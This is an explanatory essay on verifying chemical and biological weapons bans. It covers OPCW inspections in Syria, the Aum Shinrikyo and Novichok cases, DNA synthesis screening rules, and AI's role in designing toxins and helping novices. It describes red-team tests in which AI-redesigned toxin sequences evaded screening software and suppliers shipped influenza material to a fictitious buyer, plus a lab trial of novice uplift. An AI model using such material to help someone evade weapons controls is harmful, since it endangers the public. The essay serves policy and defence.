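Member states declare each year which plants handle these chemicals above set amounts. They also declare many plants that make other carbon-based chemicals, since someone could adapt the equipment to make weapons. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit and usually gives two to five days' notice. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They can take samples and analyse them on site with a portable instrument. To protect trade secrets, the instrument's software normally reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals,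 so sampling also depends on a list.

Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and in a typical year the OPCW has visited about 240 of them, or one in twenty. It returns more often to plants with the most dangerous chemicals, so an ordinary chemical factory may go many years without a visit.

Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter.

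No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a similar demand in return. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, reminded members in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot start an investigation, so only member states can act on an allegation of chemical weapons use.

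### Watching what a programme buys

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, having bought much of what it needed from foreign companies. In response, Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985 to agree on common controls. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement that now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and it has no inspectors. Members keep shared lists of chemicals and specialised plant equipment, and each requires its exporters to get a licence for them. If one member refuses a sale, the others should consult it before approving a similar one, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another member.

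Members also require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer may want them for weapons. This rule applies the general purpose criterion to exports and has the same weakness, because somebody has to know the buyer's purpose. The group's reach is also limited because China and Russia, which both have large chemical industries, are not members.

Syria bought chemicals from abroad both before and after these controls existed. In 2014, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported chemicals to Syria in the 1980s that its government had probably used to make nerve agents. In 2019, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian firms of sending chemicals to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences. The licensing rule did not stop those shipments, but it allowed Belgian customs to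 prosecute the firms and provided records to use as evidence.

### What Syria declared in 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention less than a month later, on 14 September. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, it acted quickly because Russia and the United States were pressing it to give up its arsenal, and doing so would avert American airstrikes.

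Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. The disarmament was a considerable success for the part of the programme that Syria declared.

From 2014, a team of OPCW specialists checked the rest of the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. Some samples contained traces of agents that did not fit Syria's account of its activities at a site, and the team found discrepancies in the quantities of chemicals and munitions. It eventually listed 26 outstanding issues, of which Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria either never declared or never let anyone verify.

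The attacks were further evidence. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, though Syria and Russia denied it. The sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 was especially strong evidence, because by then all the chemicals Syria had declared were gone. Either Syria had kept some back or it could still make more.

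In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. They had never done this to a member before (Newsday, 2026).

For a decade, inspectors had good reason to think that Syria's account was false, but they did not know where the missing weapons were. A special decision in 2013 gave them more legal power than usual by allowing them to visit any site that another member state linked to the programme. That power was of limited use because they did not know which sites to visit, and the Syrian government controlled the roads, the witnesses and the files.

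### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW's head to Damascus in February 2025, and inspection teams began work in March. The OPCW had information on more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

One early find was a group of decaying, buried barrels. Inspectors sampled them in August 2025, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples taken from the barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent.

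Physical evidence can easily disappear before inspectors reach it, as happened with another lead. In late January 2026, inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared gas cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard, where workers had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors visited the scrapyard and saw pieces that might have come from the cylinders, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The Syrian army opened an investigation. The loss could have been innocent, since gas cylinders are ordinary objects with scrap value.

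The inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the war in the region, and returned after security improved. In May they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites on the northern coast and in central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The rockets were the same type that struck Ghouta in 2013. The bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

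In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a newly discovered chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, in *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed since 2014. The search continues, and Sabrina Dallafior, who now leads the OPCW, said that a team had identified more suspected weapons equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

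The United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia's delegate urged the Security Council in June to treat the discoveries with caution, arguing that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself. In September Russia added that the organisation had dragged the case out for political reasons. That charge is hard to reconcile with the facts, because the OPCW refused for more than ten years to call Syria's declaration complete, and Syria has now confirmed that it left out a production facility and munitions.

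The 42 bombs were empty, so finding them does not explain what happened to the agents missing from Syria's accounts. Inspectors still have many suspected sites to examine, and some of the evidence may no longer exist. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration", and partly blames Israeli airstrikes, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

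Inspectors could tell from samples and paperwork that Syria was hiding something, but they found the bombs only with the help of a government that wanted them found. Iraq's hidden programmes similarly came to light after a defector talked. Monitoring that depends on such help can eventually expose a hidden programme, but it may not do so before the next attack.

### A cult that gave itself away

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of followers and plenty of money, tried to build a chemical arsenal like a state's. It recruited young scientists and built a sarin factory at its compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. An eighth victim died years later.

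The factory left the kind of physical signs that monitoring is meant to catch. In July 1994, people living near the compound complained of foul fumes. Police tested the soil and by November had found a residue that sarin leaves. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on its front page on 1 January 1995. Police planned a raid for 22 March, but on 20 March cult members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

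The police had eight months from the first complaints, but several things slowed them down:

- Investigators in Matsumoto at first suspected an innocent man who had reported the attack and whose own wife was among the victims.
- Separate regional police forces held different pieces of the evidence.
- Japan had no law against making sarin until after the subway attack.
- Police were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation, and officers needed protective equipment and training from the army before they could enter the site.

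The convention was not yet in force, but its inspectors probably would not have helped anyway, because they visit plants that governments declare and a cult would not declare its factory. The convention helps against such groups mainly by requiring each member to make chemical weapons a crime under its own law. With such a law, the Japanese police would have had grounds to act on the soil samples alone.

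The warning did have some effect. After the newspaper report, the cult shut down its factory and destroyed much of its stock, so it had to make the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, and the sarin was impure. A purer batch would probably have killed many more people.

### Poison in a perfume bottle

An assassin needs far less material than a cult or an army. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The attackers carried the agent in a counterfeit perfume bottle. Months later, a local man found a discarded bottle and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died from Novichok poisoning.

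The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the attack. Inspectors had correctly counted thousands of tonnes, but counting a declared stockpile cannot rule out a small secret supply. The treaty also allows small amounts for testing gas masks and antidotes, so a state can easily explain a laboratory that handles such agents. Even an inspector inside the building would have trouble telling defensive research from preparation for a murder.

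In November 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had expanded the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Using it was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers any poison used as a weapon. But the chemists could detect its use only once there was a victim to test.

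### Forty thousand molecules on a computer

The Navalny case involved one unlisted poison, but software can propose thousands. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and three colleagues described using a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules instead of medicines. Two of the four worked at a small American company that used AI to look for medicines. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers made none of them.

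The 40,000 candidates are only predictions, and many may be unstable, very hard to make or less toxic than expected. Some may already be on the schedules, since certain entries cover whole families of related chemicals. The rest would still be illegal as weapons, but they would escape routine checks because plants do not have to declare unlisted chemicals and export officials may not recognise the ingredients.

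Longer lists would not solve this. After Salisbury, the members took more than a year and a half to agree to add the Novichok agents, even though a state was known to have developed them. Listing thousands of untested candidates would overwhelm inspectors, and the list would be a public catalogue of possible weapons.

Someone still has to buy ingredients and equipment, make the substance without being poisoned, keep it from breaking down and get it to the victims. A new agent also needs testing, unlike a known one, so it is of little use to a group that only wants to kill people. It is more useful to a state that wants to defeat detectors or deny responsibility. For a group like Aum, which struggled with production despite having chemists and money, the more worrying kind of AI is probably one that gives ongoing advice on practical problems. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested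 such help in biology, and its results may not carry over to chemistry.

Controls on computer chips would do little to prevent a repeat of the 2022 experiment, which ran on the company's own server. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American policy for judging a model's danger by the computing power that goes into it. A 2023 presidential order, for instance, cited chemical weapons among its reasons for regulating very large models, but small systems built for one task fell far below its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The paper's main examples are small models for drones and for recognising parts of warships, but the toxic-molecule experiment fits its argument at least as well. For chemical weapons, the useful things to control are still sales of ingredients and equipment.

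### What the OPCW is doing about AI

The OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI and the convention in Rabat in October 2024, and a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers began studying the subject in January 2025. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026. The advisers conclude that AI could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that are not on the schedules, and that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical.

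The advisers pay particular attention to automated laboratories. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet to machines that do the experiments. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software also chooses the next experiment. Such laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, but companies are starting to sell the equipment in modules. The advisers warn that remote access and less need for human skill could change the usual indicators of weapons work. Intelligence agencies look for programmes recruiting experienced chemists and equipping buildings, but a programme might no longer have to do either.

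Automated laboratories could also give monitors a new place to check. A firm that runs experiments for outside customers can see what they order, and others can trace the chemicals and machines the firm needs. The orders are useful only if the firm reviews them and knows what to look for. The advisers recommend that the OPCW work with the developers of these laboratories, run exercises on realistic cases, and draw up indicators of AI misuse to share with member states. The OPCW cannot license a laboratory or order an AI company to change its product, so any binding rules would have to come from governments.

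The advisers also want the OPCW to use AI in its own work. Software could digitise old and new declarations, make them searchable and flag inconsistencies for a person to examine. It could also analyse satellite images to help inspectors prepare for visits, and help them identify chemicals from complicated instrument readings.

Syria would be a good place to use such tools. The Syrian government says it has given the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents, and a program that compared them with the declaration might help inspectors decide which of the suspected sites to visit first. But most of the files became available only after Assad fell, so the program would have had much less to search when Syrian forces were using the weapons.

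## Biological weapons: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Starting an epidemic takes much less material than killing thousands of people with a nerve agent, because bacteria and viruses multiply. Someone could do the work in a single room with equipment that hospitals and universities use every day, and satellite images would not reveal it.

In December 2022, a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The business sold medical test kits, and the charges against the man who ran it concerned the kits, not weapons. No search for dangerous biology had led anyone to the laboratory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions another illegal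 laboratory, near Las Vegas, whose discovery led to calls for tighter rules.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for laboratories making biological weapons, and any inspectors would struggle to decide where to look. Governments have therefore become more interested in what laboratories buy, especially synthetic DNA.

### Where a design becomes a physical thing

DNA and the related molecule RNA, together called *nucleic acids*, carry the genetic instructions of living things and viruses. These instructions are a sequence of four chemical building blocks, or *nucleotides*, which scientists write as letters. Anyone can store a virus's sequence in a file and email it, but the sequence can't affect a cell until someone makes the molecule it describes, a process called *synthesis*. Most laboratories order their DNA online from a company that makes it and ships it to them.

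Nearly all orders for synthetic DNA are for ordinary research, medicine or farming. The risk of misuse became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, using its known sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. In 2006, journalists at the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked them properly. That same year, an American advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point where customers order DNA.

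Mehta and Hopkins argue that DNA synthesis is still the best place to intervene. They write that AI can now help with nearly every stage of developing a biological weapon, but a design on a computer still has to be turned into genetic material.

Synthesis is an imperfect chokepoint, however. There are more than 700 known suppliers, and an attacker may be able to get a germ from nature or an existing collection without ordering any DNA. Screening matters most for agents that are very hard to find, such as smallpox, and for ones that do not exist yet. It is therefore well suited to the particular danger from AI design tools, because an attacker would have to make a newly invented virus.

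### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software first compares the order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous germs or toxins. It checks the order in short overlapping pieces, so a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless one still shows up. The length of these pieces is an important setting, which the American framework of 2024 initially put at 200 nucleotides and planned to reduce to 50.

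There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible DNA sequences fifty letters long, so two unrelated ones almost never match by chance. Most false alarms happen because dangerous germs share many of their genes with harmless relatives. The software picks up these shared stretches more often when it checks shorter pieces, so a person has to review more orders.

The supplier also checks the customer. Staff may confirm the buyer's identity, that their institution exists and that the order fits its work. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), summarises American guidance, which recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and recording the transfer. If an order is still doubtful, a specialist reviews it, asks the customer what it is for, and can refuse or report it.

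The customer check is needed because a sequence shows what the DNA could do but not why someone wants it. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order genes from a dangerous virus. Chemical inspectors have the same difficulty with a factory that makes phosgene.

These checks have sometimes failed badly. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent genetic material from a dangerous influenza virus to an invented organisation that had no laboratory. Thirteen of the 38 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, and 12 of those 13 sent the material. Better software would not have helped a supplier that never asked whether its customer had a laboratory. The result strongly supports having outsiders test whether companies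 keep their promise to screen.

### What the United States now requires

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening, known as NSTM-6. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or indirectly. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027.

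The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group that also works on biological threats, describes the duties in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To be certified, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
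- check who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders that it cannot resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, will also maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will test suppliers and screening services by posing as an adversarial customer (*red-teaming*). The screening services have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot keep a flagged order from them to avoid losing a customer.

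The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Screening is difficult because, after buying the machine, the customer can make sequences that no supplier sees. The policy therefore requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. It may work offline only in limited cases and under conditions that NIST has checked.

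The penalties fall mainly on researchers and their institutions. A breach can immediately end their funding and bar them from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole university. The policy also applies the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false statement about compliance can lead to a court case.

### How it differs from the 2024 framework

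President Biden's 2024 framework also tied research funding to screening, and covered sales of benchtop machines. But suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes in its guide to the framework that each supplier could choose a commercial screening program, a free one or its own. The new policy requires outside verification instead, which is probably its biggest improvement.

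The 50-nucleotide threshold, however, predates the new policy. Under the earlier timetable in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, screening was due to begin at 200 nucleotides on 26 April 2025 and at 50 on 13 October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and the new policy will take full effect about a year after the old 50-nucleotide threshold would have.

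### Private buyers, old machines and NIST's budget

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the magazine *Science*, gives the reactions of three American biosecurity experts, who all see some progress. Drew Endy of Stanford University thinks the move from voluntary to verified screening is a real advance, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects the policy to make misuse harder. The three experts' objections, like NTI's, are mostly about what the policy leaves out.

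The largest gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals who take no federal funds can still buy from any supplier. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen all their customers, and those that sell to universities may well do so. But NTI points out that nothing obliges them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy works against one only if suppliers also screen customers it doesn't require them to.

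Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy covers new machines and encourages manufacturers to take back or replace old ones, but does not require them to. This gap should shrink as the old machines wear out, though nobody has published a date by which they will be gone.

Money is a problem for NIST as well. It has to write standards, verify screening services, keep the list up to date and run tests, all within a year, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts the money is assured. The House of Representatives has passed a separate bill on screening standards, H.R. 3029, which would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50. The Senate has not passed it, and even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

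Esvelt finds some of the key wording vague, including the rules on which orders suppliers must screen, and thinks a determined buyer could exploit this. He also expects much more work for university biosafety officers.

Gronvall's broadest objection is that researchers can obtain or alter dangerous germs in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She still considers screening necessary, but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic. None of the experts has a way to make screening cover those other routes. Supporters of screening can fairly reply that blocking one route is worth the modest cost, as long as nobody treats screening as a complete defence.

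### What Congress could add

A funding condition only reaches people who want the funding. To cover everyone else, Congress would have to pass a law, and members have introduced two bipartisan bills. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Congress, 2026), which would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to customers in the United States, wherever the company is and whoever pays.

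The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to update them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random times, and the government could withdraw a supplier's approval after a grace period. Courts could fine companies that broke the rules up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from the customer check.

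Each supplier sees only its own orders, so it cannot tell what the same customer is buying elsewhere. To address this, S. 3741 would also set up a shared system in which suppliers could submit information about suspicious orders while protecting their customers' privacy.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. Members introduced it on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants sponsors to merge them. It also wants the law to cover sales to foreign customers and to let NIST test screening services with AI-designed sequences. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for the next one, when members would have to reintroduce the bills.

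Industry support for mandatory screening is unusually strong. The Office of Senator Cotton lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the backers of S. 3741. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Companies have commercial reasons to support such a law. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, and AI companies would gain a safeguard that somebody else runs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

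### Rules in other countries

Britain has detailed guidance that covers benchtop machines as well as DNA orders, but suppliers don't have to follow it. The European Union is considering a law with heavy fines. New Zealand's government put screening into a wider bill on gene technology, which has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

| | Who has to comply | Enforcement | Status |
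|---|---|---|---|
| **US framework, 2024** | Recipients of federal life-science money | Funding condition; suppliers vouch for themselves | Replaced |
| **US policy NSTM-6, 2026** | Recipients of federal life-science money | Verified screening; loss of funding for up to five years | Full force in October 2027 |
| **US bill S. 3741** | All suppliers to US customers | Audits and surprise tests; up to $750,000 | In committee |
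| **EU Biotech Act** | All suppliers and manufacturers in the EU | National audits; fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| **New Zealand bill** | Suppliers, including private ones | Approval of suppliers; offences for breaches | Stalled |
| **UK guidance, 2024** | Nobody; voluntary | None | Published |

Most suppliers are in countries with no rules. Zakaria and colleagues report that public information shows screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few of those countries regulate DNA synthesis.

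China has no national rules on screening either, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its standards. Export licences, such as those the Australia Group coordinates, cover some dangerous genetic material, but they depend on fixed lists and do not apply to sales within a country.

Mehta and Hopkins think the United States could raise screening standards abroad without a treaty. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants to sell to them would have to follow American rules. Once the company has a screening system, it may screen all its customers' orders, so they estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. They assume the rules would cover the whole American market, which would require a law like S. 3741. NSTM-6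 gives foreign suppliers less reason to screen because it affects only their federally funded customers.

Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set ambitious targets for screening in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). They propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want to keep it unclear which suppliers are still lax, so that an attacker cannot simply pick one. This conflicts somewhat with the interests of honest customers and regulators, who want to know which suppliers are reliable.

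### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

A supplier that screens every order can still miss a dangerous sequence if its software doesn't recognise it. Older programs mainly check whether an order closely resembles a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Biologists use AI protein-design tools to develop medicines and enzymes, but the same tools can produce a protein that may do the same job as a known one while resembling it much less.

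Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft tested this with partners who make DNA or screening software. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*. They used freely available AI software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, then ran the sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

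The programs recognised the original proteins well but were unreliable on the altered ones. The weakest of the four flagged fewer than a quarter of the altered versions. The researchers reported this to the developers, who worked on fixes before the results became public. The programs then flagged a little over 70% of the altered versions on average, and about 97% of those that a computer model rated most likely to work.

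The higher figure is more relevant, since a toxin that no longer works is harmless and should pass screening. But that figure depends on the model's predictions about which proteins would work, and missing 3% of a large number still lets through a fair number of sequences. An attacker who got one of them past the software would not know whether it worked without testing it in a laboratory. The result is encouraging because suppliers could fix the weakness within months by updating their software, much faster than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok agents to their list.

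The repair is not permanent. Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the updated programs differed in how well they handled harder cases. Mehta and Hopkins warn that any policy relying on a fixed list could soon be out of date. Researchers are trying to predict what a sequence would do instead of only checking what it looks like, and S. 3741 would have NIST build prototype models for this. The Microsoft team withheld the riskiest details of its work, and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, decides which researchers may see them.

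### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone who obtains the DNA still has to use it, and opinions differ most on how much AI helps with that. The best direct evidence so far is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and included five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned the 153 participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

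The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

The estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 has a wide range, from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. Still, the trial makes a dramatic effect unlikely for the models it tested.

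A moderate gain at each step could still matter in a long task. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of success at each of five independent steps. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step by a factor of 1.4, to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. No such increase appeared in the trial, though it had too few participants to rule out a smaller one. Real steps are also not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them.

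### What AI developers have concluded

Large AI companies test their models before release against danger thresholds they set themselves. The thresholds OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 had two main levels for biology. A model reached the lower level, roughly, if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The higher level covered help for experts or state programmes, including help with new kinds of weapon. A company whose model reaches a threshold has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

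In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. In one of its tests, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies have kept such safeguards on the stronger general-purpose models they have released since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

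"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "can", and it is based mostly on written tests. Anthropic made its decision shortly before Hong and colleagues began their trial, and OpenAI made its decision while the trial was running. The companies saw large gains in planning and answering questions, while the trial found small and uncertain gains in lab work. Both findings may be correct.

The thresholds also cover only models from companies that choose to set them. Many specialised AI tools for biology come from universities, which often let anyone download them. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 375 biological AI models in early 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards. The Microsoft team used tools of this kind.

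### Is skill still the barrier?

People who think hands-on skill remains the main obstacle can point to the trial, in which most novices failed with or without AI, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy. Laboratory work also depends on habits that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a culture looks slightly wrong. On this view, a chatbot is most useful to people who already have training, and few people have both the training and the wish to cause an epidemic.

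People who think AI is lowering the barrier cite the same trial, noting that the AI group was ahead on most tasks even though many users had little practice in getting good answers from the models. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Current ones can examine photographs of an experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is close to the help a novice would get from an experienced colleague. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based results, in which novices with AI often outperformed experts, also support this view. Automated laboratories could further reduce the manual work required.

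The second reading seems more likely to be right that the barrier is falling, but nobody has measured how fast. It is hard to infer from the trial what a novice could do with a current model, or from the developers' tests what would happen in a lab. The case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how fast the barrier is falling, because a novice with a chatbot and a trained biologist would both have to obtain the genetic material.

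Repeating the trial with newer models would be the most direct way to settle the matter, but such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had replaced the models tested.

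## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors, and the watch for outbreaks

Screening DNA orders can stop a customer who needs a supplier, but a government with its own institutes and germ collections does not need one. The Soviet Union, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, had many of both. It helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and in the same years it expanded the work the treaty banned.

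Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. Biopreparat, military laboratories and several ministries together employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

### What outsiders saw

American satellites photographed some of the sites, and by 1975 newspapers were reporting that intelligence analysts found them suspicious. But the pictures showed only buildings, fences and storage tanks. The treaty also allows research on defences against germs, so even a guarded military laboratory did not prove a violation.

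The best evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and sent doctors to America in 1988 to present the case. Some American scientists found this explanation plausible because animals in the region did catch anthrax naturally.

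The form of the disease could have settled the question. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that natural anthrax is almost always a skin infection, so cases caused by inhaling the bacteria should raise suspicion. But foreign doctors could not examine the patients, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city. The team asked families where the victims had been during the day and marked the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip running south from a military compound, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather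 records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979.

The number of victims is still uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths.

The outbreak pointed to one compound, but a defector revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the network's purpose. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four of its sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and said the work was defensive. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied much of the remaining detail. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

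### Why size did not give the programme away

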